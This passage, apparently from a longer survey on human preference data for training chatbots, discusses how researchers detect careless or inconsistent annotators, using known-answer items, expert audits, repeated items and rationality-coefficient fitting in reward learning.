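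To avoid choosing such a rule, Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 9.2 percent of these pairs. Jha calls this a floor, because unanimous pairs are probably easier than the rest. But the same 265 or so reversals make up only 2.5 percent of the full dataset, while one rule that turns split decisions into wins raises the figure to 29.8 percent.

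These reversals don't prove that experts and crowdworkers have different standards. Suppose everyone, expert or not, has an 80 percent chance of preferring reply A. If we draw two pairs of people and keep only the cases where both pairs are unanimous, the pairs will choose opposite winners 11 percent of the time by chance. To isolate the effect of expertise, Jha would need to compare one pair of experts with another, but MultiPref has only two experts per item.

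Both groups nevertheless ranked the six chatbots in the dataset in the same order, because many of the differences cancelled out over thousands of comparisons. They don't cancel out in this way when annotators are scored against an answer key, because each annotator is marked on individual items.

Greater expertise does not necessarily bring agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used shared scoring instructions to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The reliability of their ratings still ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the qualities they rated. Perfect reliability would be 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm.

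In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another emphasised keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. People can invent reasons afterwards, as Wu's experiment shows, but the ratings also differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, which random lapses would not produce. Some of the gap could come from one psychiatrist being a harsher marker. Still, the others would have failed an answer key based on any one psychiatrist's ratings most often on the replies where a bad answer could do the most harm.

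An answer key written by one MultiPref expert would have a similar problem. Another expert who agreed with the first as often as MultiPref's experts agree with each other would match only about half of the key. They would fail the 70 or 80 percent pass marks that crowdsourcing platforms often use, despite being as qualified as whoever wrote the key.

Requesters can reduce the problem by keeping only items on which several experts independently agree. Two experts are too few, because they will agree half the time even on a pair that divides experts evenly. Five will all agree on such a pair only one time in 16. But the items kept this way will be unusually clear, so they will mostly catch annotators who aren't reading.

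A key can also accept more than one answer and reject only the bad ones. For the newspaper item, a requester could accept both neutral and contradiction and fail only those who choose entailment, which all four annotators rejected. This works because the task has three labels. When annotators choose between two chatbot replies and could reasonably prefer either, a key that accepts both can't catch any mistakes.

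## Attention tests and repeated items in language-model preference data

A comparison of chatbot replies can serve as a known-answer item if only one reply addresses the prompt. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used tests of this kind when they collected the Community Alignment dataset for Meta in 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons in which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose their favourite of four replies.

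### Screening annotators for Community Alignment

Every annotator began with ten training tasks. Attention tests made up 9.4 percent of these tasks, or slightly less than one per person, and the team removed anyone who failed two or more. This rule probably caught few careless annotators. If the tests were distributed randomly, only about a quarter of annotators saw two or more, and someone who clicked through all ten tasks without reading them would have failed two or more only about 15 percent of the time.

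The tests were better suited to judging groups. The team divided annotators into queues of 500 people from one country and language. A queue could start on the real comparisons only after its members had passed at least 85 percent of their tests. Each queue would take about 470 tests, enough to estimate its pass rate to within about three percentage points. But the threshold was lenient. Someone who picks one of four replies at random fails three times in four, so members of a queue that barely passed might have been answering one task in five without reading.

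Annotators also had to explain their choices in writing. Auditors rated a sample of the explanations from the training phase, and at least 85 percent of a queue's explanations had to be of medium or high quality. During the main phase, the team asked for explanations on 28 percent of annotations. It removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones, copied and pasted them, or seemed to have used AI. Counting every kind of check, the team removed more than 350 annotators for multiple failures.

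An annotator with unusual tastes can pass this kind of audit by explaining them, which is an advantage over an answer key. But the audit also measures how well people write. Annotators had to give their reasons in English, although 66 percent of the comparisons were in other languages, so the team may have lost careful annotators who wrote English poorly. A good explanation is also limited evidence of a careful choice, because people in Wu's experiment fluently justified replies they had rejected.

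Zhang, Milli and colleagues describe attention tests only for the training phase. After training, the median annotator completed 26 conversations, and one completed 249. If an annotator started carefully but lost interest later, only their written explanations could have revealed it.

### Checking annotators against an expert

Liu and colleagues studied how a company could measure how carefully annotators judge the real comparisons. In their version of the considered-or-lapse model, η (eta) is the probability that an annotator judges a pair carefully, which equals one minus the lapse rate.

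The company could ask an expert to judge some of the same pairs and count how often the two agree. How often a careful annotator agrees with the expert depends on how similar their preferences are. Let p be the probability that a careful annotator prefers reply A, and p_e the probability that the expert does. For each pair of replies, Liu and colleagues define

c = 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½),

and they write c̄ for the average of c over all the pairs. Then

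agreement with an expert = (1 + c̄η)/2.

If the annotator and the expert are both certain to choose the same reply on every pair, as with known-answer items, c̄ is 1 and the formula gives an error rate of half the lapse rate. If either of them is equally likely to choose each reply, c̄ is 0, and if they tend to choose opposite replies, it is negative.

Suppose the annotator has an 80 percent chance of preferring reply A and the expert has a 90 percent chance. Then c is 0.48. They agree 74 percent of the time if the annotator is always careful and 50 percent of the time if the annotator never reads the replies. If both have only a 60 percent chance of preferring A, an annotator who is always careful agrees with the expert 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for one who never reads the replies.

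An audit needs many more judgments when the pairs are close calls. Suppose an auditor knows what share of careful people prefer each reply, and wants to distinguish a fully careful annotator from one who clicks at random on a fifth of the pairs. On a pair where 99 percent prefer A, the careful annotator picks A 99 percent of the time and the other annotator 89 percent. On a pair where 60 percent prefer A, the figures are 60 and 58 percent.

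The auditor can make two errors, passing the careless annotator or failing the careful one. Liu and colleagues show that the probabilities of these errors must add up to at least

½e^(−nD),

where n is the number of labels and D measures how different the two annotators' labels are on an average pair. To bring the total down to 10 percent, the auditor needs at least 10 labels if every pair has a 99 percent favourite. With 80 percent favourites, the minimum is about 150, and with 60 percent favourites it is about 1,900.

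Real datasets mix clear and close pairs. Liu and colleagues estimated how close the pairs were in four datasets, partly using existing reward models. In three (PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra), the close pairs are the reason each annotator would need to provide at least 100 to 500 labels. In Skywork, most pairs had a clear favourite, so each annotator would need to provide far fewer.

A weekly audit of an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week could mean checking several hundred pairs. Liu and colleagues point out that a company with enough experts to do this could have them label the data instead, but would then need a way to assess the experts.

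The formula also requires the auditor to know c̄, which may differ between annotators. Suppose c̄ is usually 0.5, so a careful annotator agrees with the expert 75 percent of the time. Another annotator is just as careful but has unusual tastes, which give a c̄ of 0.2 and an agreement rate of 60 percent. An auditor who assumes the usual c̄ will conclude that this person is careful only 40 percent of the time.

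### Checking annotators against themselves

Liu and colleagues therefore recommend showing annotators some pairs twice. They use δ (delta) for the instability of careful answers, and assume that an annotator who is being careful changes their answer with probability δ/2. This gives

agreement with oneself = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

With repeats, the expert's tastes don't matter, and the annotator's tastes matter only if they are unstable. The typical error in estimating η is proportional to 1/(c̄√n) with expert checks and to 1/((1 − δ)√n) with repeats, so repeats are more informative whenever 1 − δ is larger than c̄. On pairs where both the annotator and the expert have a 60 percent chance of preferring A, c̄ is only 0.04. Even if δ were as high as 0.6, the company would need about 100 times as many expert checks as repeats for the same precision.

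This comparison is probably too favourable to repeats, because the model uses the same δ for every pair. People are likely to waver more when two replies seem almost equally good to them, so repeated items should also become less informative for those pairs. Repeats may still be better than an expert's opinion in these cases, but by a smaller margin than the formula gives.

Consistency is also easy to fake. Someone who always picks the reply on the left will give the same answer every time a pair is repeated. Switching the sides, as Clayton and colleagues did in their conjoint surveys, would expose that habit, but not the habit of always picking the longer reply to save effort.

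Faking matters more if pay depends on consistency. Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for annotators who pass a threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Under both, the company does worse than if it could observe carefulness directly, but monitoring more items reduces the loss. When the company monitors four times as many items, the loss falls to about a quarter of its original size with steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half with a threshold bonus. In this model, annotators choose only how careful to be, but real annotators could also collect full pay by consistently applying a simple rule.

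### A retest after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of this kind. The study examined whether people like chatbot replies that use personal information about them. Participants supplied their past ChatGPT queries and facts about their lives, then compared two replies to each query. The same model wrote both replies but had access to the personal facts for only one. Participants answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. The researchers removed 151 of the 972 main judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

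Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply on 51 pairs, or 68.0 percent. Agreement was 73.9 percent (34 of 46) when they had originally called a reply "much better" and 58.6 percent (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few pairs, this difference could easily be due to chance, though we would expect stronger preferences to be more stable.

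Putting 68 percent into Liu and colleagues' formula gives η(1 − δ) = 0.36. The participants may have always been careful but had very unstable preferences (δ = 0.64), or they may have had perfectly stable preferences but judged only 36 percent of the pairs carefully. Intermediate values of η and δ that give the same result fit equally well.

Known-answer items could help separate these explanations by providing an estimate of η. The table shows what different error rates would imply, assuming two possible answers per item. The last two columns divide the 32 percent of repeats that did not match into those caused by lapses and those that occur despite careful judgement.

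| Errors on known-answer items | η | δ | Mismatches from lapses | Mismatches despite care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0% | 32% |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 5% | 27% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 20% | 12% |
| 32% | 0.36 | 0.00 | 32% | 0% |

With an error rate of 5 percent, for example, we would attribute most of the mismatches to unstable preferences. But this assumes that annotators make mistakes at the same rate on repeated items as on known-answer items. If the known-answer items are too easy, we would mistake some careless answers for unstable preferences.

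A high δ would not explain why careful people changed their answers either. They might have found the replies almost equally good, or their circumstances might have changed. For example, one participant in the study asked when to work on a presentation due the next day, and a different reply might well seem most useful once the presentation is over.

Liu and colleagues' formula also assumes that an annotator is either careful both times they see a pair or careless both times. Independent lapses seem more realistic when the two judgements are three days apart. The probability of being careful both times is then η², which replaces η in the formula. If preferences are perfectly stable, 68 percent agreement then implies that participants were careful on 60 percent of pairs instead of 36 percent. The true-and-error model gives the same result.

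All 75 pairs began with a preference for one reply, but participants could choose "about the same" on the retest, which would count as a mismatch. Someone clicking at random on the five-point scale would therefore match their original choice only 40 percent of the time, while the formula assumes 50 percent. Moving to a tie is also a smaller change than switching to the other reply. If 18 percent of retest judgments were ties, as in the main data, participants chose a reply both times on about 61 pairs and picked the same one on roughly 83 percent of those. Using only those pairs would raise η(1 − δ) from 0.36 to about 0.66.

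How we interpret these repeats also affects how we judge a reward model. The researchers tested theirs on 291 "much better" comparisons, and it predicted 72.8 percent of the choices, which they describe as approaching the retest agreement of 73.9 percent. But retest agreement is not necessarily the limit on a model's accuracy. If participants are certain about some pairs and choose at random on the others, no model can do better than 73.9 percent. If they are equally inconsistent on every pair, each answer matches their usual preference about 85 percent of the time, and a better model could reach that level.

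### Accidental repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms

Some people change their answers because they never had an opinion. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes, following a 1964 study by Philip Converse. He found that people often gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF datasets contain many non-attitudes, which developers treat as preferences.

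Most of these datasets have no planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where the same person had happened to give ratings on similar prompts. They used two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, 1,500 people rated chatbot replies. In *PluriHarms* (2026), annotators in the United States rated how harmful prompts were, without seeing any replies. The researchers called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

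By this measure, 35.7 percent of 673 similar pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The rate for PRISM is less clear, because the main analysis gives 19.9 percent of 683 pairs, while a robustness check with the same similarity threshold gives 54.9 percent of 43,933 pairs.

Many of the PRISM pairs were also not true repeats. The main analysis classed 136 pairs as inconsistent. Nearly all of these had identical prompts, but only 65 also had virtually identical replies, and giving different scores to different replies is not inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues looked more closely at the 44 pairs in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same, and sorted them into four categories.

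| Category | Interpretation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no real preference | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The annotator formed a view on the spot, based on whatever stood out | 14 | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The annotator misread the reply or misunderstood the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
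| Genuine but unsettled preference | The annotator cared about the issue but had not made up their mind | 1 | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person, rated 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues did not interview the annotators, so they classified the cases from their own reading of the content. They called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the change. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges fell into this category, and none of the cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks did. They see this pattern as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but this reasoning is partly circular because they had used the type of content to assign the categories.

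A lapse in attention could produce the same ratings as a non-attitude, since someone who moved the slider without reading might well rate a greeting 10 one day and 100 another. The researchers mostly identified inattention from high scores given to bad replies, so they would probably have classed a careless rating of an acceptable greeting as a non-attitude. PRISM participants also saw replies from several models, and a plain greeting may have seemed better or worse depending on the replies next to it.

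Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently and that different mental states can produce identical ratings. They examined only ratings that had changed by at least 15 points, so the 57 percent they classed as non-attitudes is a share of these inconsistent cases, not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

### Small changes in wording

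PluriHarms had no identical repeats, so the researchers compared ratings of seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. On those three, 16.7 percent of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request with different technical wording.

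A gap of 100 points is hard to explain by any sincere view of harm. But the smaller differences are more ambiguous, because a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Both prompts in one supposedly equivalent pair ask how to find weaknesses in an app, but only the first specifies "without exploiting them", and the second asks for "detailed steps". An annotator could reasonably think the second was riskier. Annotators also rated one of the reactor prompts 15 points higher than the other on average, which suggests that the wording affected many people in the same direction.

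Rewording a question is therefore a less certain test than repeating it exactly. It can reveal that an annotator is reacting to superficial details, but only if the researcher is right that the details are superficial, so the researcher still needs a kind of answer key for which prompts mean the same thing.

### What happens when researchers filter by consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether removing inconsistent annotators changes which prompts a dataset labels as harmful. To score each annotator, they sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and measured how much the person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means that the person rated prompts on the same theme more alike than prompts in general. The researchers treat a high ratio as a sign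 of inconsistency.

The half of annotators with lower ratios rated prompts an average of 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did. This figure is the gap between the two groups, although the paper's summary presents it as the shift that filtering produces. Keeping only the consistent, lower-ratio half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

The paper also reports that filtering reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. This figure is hard to reconcile with the appendix, where the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote. The verdict changed, compared with drawing from everyone, for 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half.

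Some reversals would happen even if the two halves had the same opinions. When 55 percent of annotators consider a prompt harmful, a majority of five randomly chosen annotators will reach the opposite verdict 41 percent of the time. Repeating the comparison with two randomly chosen halves would show how many reversals to expect by chance.

A more basic problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether people change their minds, because two prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Annotators gave an average of 6 points to a question about which degrees Goldman Sachs executives hold, and 51 points to one about the personal details a school records about its pupils. If both belong to the privacy theme, someone who notices the difference will have more varied ratings than someone who considers every privacy question equally harmful. The researchers' statistical model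 supports this concern, attributing about half of the variation in the ratio to the theme and only about 11 percent to the annotator.

The more permissive annotators may therefore have been careless, or they may have sincerely considered more of the prompts harmless. Filtering them out by this ratio would make the dataset stricter about harm, but not necessarily closer to what people believe. PluriHarms provides some evidence of stable differences between people. It reports that models which took account of individual annotators predicted ratings better than models based on the consensus, which would not have been possible if the annotators had answered at random.

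### Other explanations for the inconsistency

One objection Ghafouri and colleagues address is that their annotators were just inattentive. They reply that inconsistencies also appear among people who pass attention checks, and vary with the wording and subject of the prompt. Blind clicking is therefore unlikely to explain all of these inconsistencies, but inattention could still explain some of the variation by subject, because people probably skim some subjects more than others.

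Another objection is that a more elaborate noise model could handle the problem by, for example, giving each annotator and each item its own error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this can work for constructed preferences. If someone picks reply A in 75 percent of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference for A. They argue that other cases need different remedies, such as discarding non-attitudes and rewriting confusing questions. This is sensible if a developer can identify the categories, but doing so takes considerable judgement, as the 44 PRISM cases show.

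Errors that favour each answer equally average out in large datasets, but more data won't remove a bias that pushes many annotators in the same direction. It is unclear whether the inconsistencies do much damage in practice. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that filtering or reweighting annotators produces a better reward model. They also accept that human preferences may become less important as developers train more on tasks with checkable answers, though they expect preferences to remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

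The last objection to repeating items is cost. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5 percent of 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that people without an opinion don't have to invent one. They suggest interviews for consistent misunderstandings, which repeats can't detect.

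They consider 15 to 20 repeats per person enough to estimate individual consistency reliably, which seems optimistic. If an annotator gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, the Wilson interval for their long-run agreement runs from 58 to 92 percent. Many annotators would also see fewer repeats than that. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, so repeating 5 percent of them would give about three repeats.

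## Reward-learning experiments with a known reward

Repeated items show how consistent an annotator is, but a consistent annotator can still choose badly by their own standards. Researchers in reward learning, which tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour, have tried another kind of control. They give someone a known goal in the form of a reward, which assigns points to each outcome, and measure how far the person's behaviour departs from the best way of pursuing that goal. They then allow for the same departures when they infer a goal they don't know. The main experiments used simulated people or a handful of volunteers in simple games, so the results are preliminary.

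### The rationality coefficient

Reward learning usually describes human error with the Boltzmann choice rule, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βr). Here r is the option's reward and β is the rationality coefficient. With two options, this becomes

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B))),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with β added. A person with a β of zero chooses at random. As β rises, the person picks the better option more reliably.

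Choices alone can't reveal β. A person picks A over B 73 percent of the time if A is worth one point more and β is 1, but also if A is worth two points more and β is 0.5. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) gives the example of a highly rational player in a low-stakes game, who behaves like a highly irrational player in a high-stakes one. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers need a known reward to estimate β, and that the usual formula omits β, which amounts to setting it to 1.

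This is harmless if the researcher only wants to know which option one person likes best, because doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking. It matters more when the researcher has to decide how much to trust different people or kinds of answer. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates a separate β for each worker, ranging from 1 for a reliable worker, through 0 for a spammer, to −1 for one who reverses every answer. Workers who compare the same items can be ranked against each other, although the overall scale is still set by convention. But the model assumes that everyone shares the same rewards, so a careful worker with the opposite tastes would look the same as one who deliberately reverses every answer.

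### Why behaviour alone can't reveal a goal

The missing scale is a mild form of a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person in terms of a reward and a planner. The planner turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, which is what the person does in each situation.

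Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner would produce that policy from that reward. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. This planner is compatible with every reward, so the policy doesn't rule any of them out.

Suppose an annotator always picks the longer reply. They may prefer detail and choose correctly, dislike detail and choose wrongly every time, or have no preference and pick the longer reply out of habit. More comparisons won't tell these explanations apart, because all three predict the same choices.

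Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The habit explanation is very short, since it contains little beyond the policy itself. The explanation in which the person gets everything backwards is hardly longer than the true one, because it only adds a minus sign to both the planner and the reward. They conjecture that a realistic account is longer than the habit explanation, because it has to specify each human bias and its strength. The whole argument assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

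They conclude that inferring goals requires "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as sensible behaviour. The answer key for a known-answer item is such an assumption. In the science essay test, the researchers assumed that a careful person would choose the essay, and no number of observed choices could have proved this.

More recently, Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, found similar limits in a more realistic model, where β varies between pairs of replies because some differences are easy to notice and others take effort. Suppose reply A is best, B is second and C is worst. Because A's advantages are subtle, people choose it over B only 60 percent of the time and over C only 60 percent of the time, but they choose B over C 88 percent of the time. If each pair appears equally often, B wins 64 percent of its comparisons and A wins 60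 percent. A Bradley–Terry model therefore ranks B first, even though people choose A over B more often than not.

Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare replies from anonymous chatbots. The votes contained cycles too large to be sampling noise, which no single set of scores could reproduce. Uneven attention would create such cycles, but so could voters with different tastes.

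*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers people who learn from experience. A player whose slot machine pays out half the time, but who mistakes one loss in five for a win, behaves exactly like a player who sees every outcome correctly on a machine that pays out 60 percent of the time. An observer who sees only their choices can't distinguish them. The observer may do better by forcing a long run of losses. An unbiased player then leaves the machine, while a player with strong confirmation bias explains the losses away and stays. The test fails for a player who overlooks some wins but never mistakes a loss for a win, because that player sees a run of losses correctly.

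### Learning how a simulated person plans

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much known rewards help in learning such biases. Their opening example is a student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. A program that assumed the student was rational apart from random noise couldn't infer that the student had underestimated the work. A program that attributed the behavior to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night.

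The experiment used simulated demonstrators in gridworlds, small maps in which a character moves from square to square. Each map had 14 by 14 squares, seven of them with rewards or penalties. A move could slip sideways. One demonstrator planned perfectly and five had biases. Two of these overvalued immediate rewards, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. The researchers also made a noisy version of each, for 12 demonstrators in all.

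Shah and colleagues had 8,000 policies from each demonstrator, one per map. They revealed the rewards for 7,000 of the maps and trained a neural network to predict the demonstrator's moves from a map and its rewards. They then froze the network and adjusted the unknown rewards on the other 1,000 maps until the network reproduced the demonstrator's moves. They scored the result by calculating how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

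They compared this with three methods that used no known rewards. One started from a network that imitated a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The other two assumed throughout that the demonstrator was either noisily rational, in the Boltzmann sense, or optimal. The table also gives separate averages for the six demonstrators without noise and the six with it.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All 12 demonstrators |
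|---|---|---|---|
| Planner learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Planner and rewards learned together | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Assumed noisily rational | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Assumed optimal | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |

Using known rewards gave the best average result, but only because some demonstrators were noisy. Without noise, assuming that every demonstrator was optimal worked just as well, even for the biased ones. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals its location, and a perfect planner can then go straight there. Biases that affected only the demonstrator's route therefore did little harm in this test.

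The method without known rewards still relied on the strong assumption that demonstrators are close to optimal. When the researchers removed the starting point based on a perfect planner, the average fell from 86.4 to 2.6 percent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this problem, which arises because nothing leads a network without such a starting point to a sensible planner rather than one that gets everything backwards.

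The learned network was also only an approximate planner. To measure how much this lowered the score, Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning calculation. For the perfect demonstrator, the score rose from 86.9 percent with known rewards to 98.1 percent. They conclude that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the benefit of learning about biases. This holds for the demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner averaged 96 percent. Over all 12 demonstrators it averaged only 71.9 percent, because it did very badly with some of the noisy ones, so exact planning does not correct for a wrong assumption about errors.

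Each demonstrator planned in the same way on every map, so the transfer assumption held by design. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption for people, who probably use different shortcuts for different tasks. Even if it held for people, few researchers could collect 7,000 human policies for known goals.

### Fitting β from twenty answers

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) kept the Boltzmann rule and estimated only β, which is much less demanding than learning a whole planner. They gave a simulated person four calibration rewards, one after another, and asked for five responses to each. The person could respond by demonstrating a good route, choosing between two routes, or deciding when to stop a moving robot. They then chose the β that made these responses most probable and used it to infer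 an unknown reward from five more responses.

If one route is worth a point more than another and the person picks it 15 times out of 20, the best estimate of β is 1.1. The Wilson interval for the person's long-run success rate is 53 to 89 percent, which corresponds to a β from 0.1 to 2.1, so 20 comparisons give only a rough estimate. Twenty demonstrations should give a better one, because each involves many separate moves.

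In simulations with Boltzmann errors, the fitted β worked almost as well as the true one, and much better than the default of 1 when the person made many errors. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. Suppose a person slips and chooses a route worth two points less than the alternative. With β at 0.5, the formula gives this error a probability of 27 percent under the person's true goal, so the goal remains plausible. With β at 5, the probability is about one in 22,000, so a single slip nearly rules out the true goal. Similarly, one blink by Wichmann and Hill's imaginary observer distorted the whole curve when the lapse rate was fixed at zero.

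If β is set too low, good answers count as weaker evidence than they are. The true goal still fits a careful person's choices better than a goal that favors the opposite choices, but the researcher needs more answers to be sure. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side. This advice is less safe when a program uses β to decide what to ask next. In one simulation, the person was very good at comparisons and very bad at demonstrations, and the program asked less useful questions when it used a default β of 1 for both.

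Ghosal and colleagues also tested the method on seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person received five reward functions and gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each. The researchers used four of the rewards to fit β and tried to recover the fifth. The fitted β worked better than the default for demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult by giving the controls slippery dynamics. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit of fitting β was especially large when the program could choose whether to ask for a comparison or a demonstration.

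These results support fitting β separately for each kind of task, but seven people are too few to show how much this usually helps. The researchers also assigned the fifth goal, so the study tested whether β transfers between assigned goals, not whether it transfers to something the person wants.

### When β transfers to a new goal

Real errors are partly systematic, so Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with biases. Short-sighted people gave too little weight to later rewards, and optimistic people overestimated the chance that a move would turn out well. Neither type follows the Boltzmann rule exactly for any value of β.

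For short-sighted demonstrators, the best-fitting β was nearly the same across rewards, so a value fitted on the calibration rewards could be used for a new reward, and it recovered that reward better than the default did. For optimistic demonstrators, β varied more between rewards, and fitting it brought no improvement. This is probably because an optimist's errors depend on where the good and bad outcomes are, which changes with the reward. An optimist might look careful when the shortest route is safe and reckless when it runs past a penalty.

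Even a stable β does not ensure that the method infers the reward accurately. With extreme short-sightedness, β hardly varied and the Boltzmann rule described the behaviour well, but the method still did worse than one that knew the exact bias. Someone who barely looks ahead behaves much the same whatever the distant rewards are, so many different reward functions fit their behaviour about equally well.

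A researcher with several calibration goals can check the transfer assumption by fitting β to each goal separately. If the values differ widely, their average is likely to predict β poorly for the next goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that random noise around the best choice can't account for all the ways people fall short of it. Other researchers try to model particular biases instead. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer a driver's attentional biases from the driver's behavior, though they tested this on simulated drivers in scenarios recorded on real roads.

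### Giving people a stand-in goal

Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes researchers can "incept" a reward into someone's head. A simulated person adopts any reward exactly, but a real person has to understand it, remember it and be willing to pursue it. If a participant misunderstands the assigned reward, the researcher will count sincere answers as errors and estimate too low a β.

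*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes an attempt to teach such a goal to workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers learned to direct a delivery van, with rewards expressed in dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and coins, roadblocks and road surfaces had smaller effects. The workers practised on several maps, compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes, and took a comprehension test. The researchers removed people who scored poorly or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

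Even with a known goal, it was not obvious which answers were errors. A researcher can value a route by the total money the van earns along it or by its regret, which is how far its moves fall short of the best ones available. A route that stops just before the destination earns little but may contain no bad decisions, so grading these workers by the money earned would have marked some sensible answers wrong. Regret predicted people's choices better than total money did, with an average prediction error of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Random guessing has an error of 0.69.

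Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used a similar delivery game to test whether people could learn to answer the way a formula assumes. They trained groups of ten to judge routes by either money earned or regret, and each group's answers moved towards the rule it had learned. Other groups had the same training but then judged routes in a new spaceship game with different rewards, and only those trained on money earned showed a clear effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired the other group.

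Asking people "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of which path they preferred also moved their answers slightly towards the sum of rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues multiplied the known rewards by whatever constant best fitted the answers, which is equivalent to fitting β, but they used it to compare models of choice and did not apply it to an unknown goal. Their results suggest that a β measured with one set of instructions may not hold with another.

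Stand-in goals remain common in robotics. In the user study in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), participants learned that a robot carrying coffee should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and a person. They also saw three example movements before answering ten comparisons for each of two tasks. A list like this doesn't specify how much each goal matters, so someone who cares more about the laptop than the researchers intended could give a considered answer that looks like a mistake.

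### Tests with language models

A language model can receive a stand-in goal in its instructions. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers gave models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI a goal that required several abilities, and used smaller subtasks to measure each ability separately. They could then compare a model's performance with what it should have achieved by fully using those abilities. Most of the models fell short. The subtasks help separate a lack of skill from a failure to apply it.

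Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, estimated β separately for each comparison used to train a language model. They took questions with known answers and paired the right answer with one that reflected a common bias, such as judging a detailed story more probable than a simpler one. They then simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Another language model estimated how likely each choice was to reflect bias, and choices it rated as more likely to be biased received a lower β. With the larger of their two datasets, the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct this model's estimates where they tended to be in the wrong direction.

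The resulting model chose unbiased answers more often than one trained with a fixed β. But the annotators were simulated and every question had a right answer. On the necklace pair, the same method might treat a genuine preference for detail as a bias.

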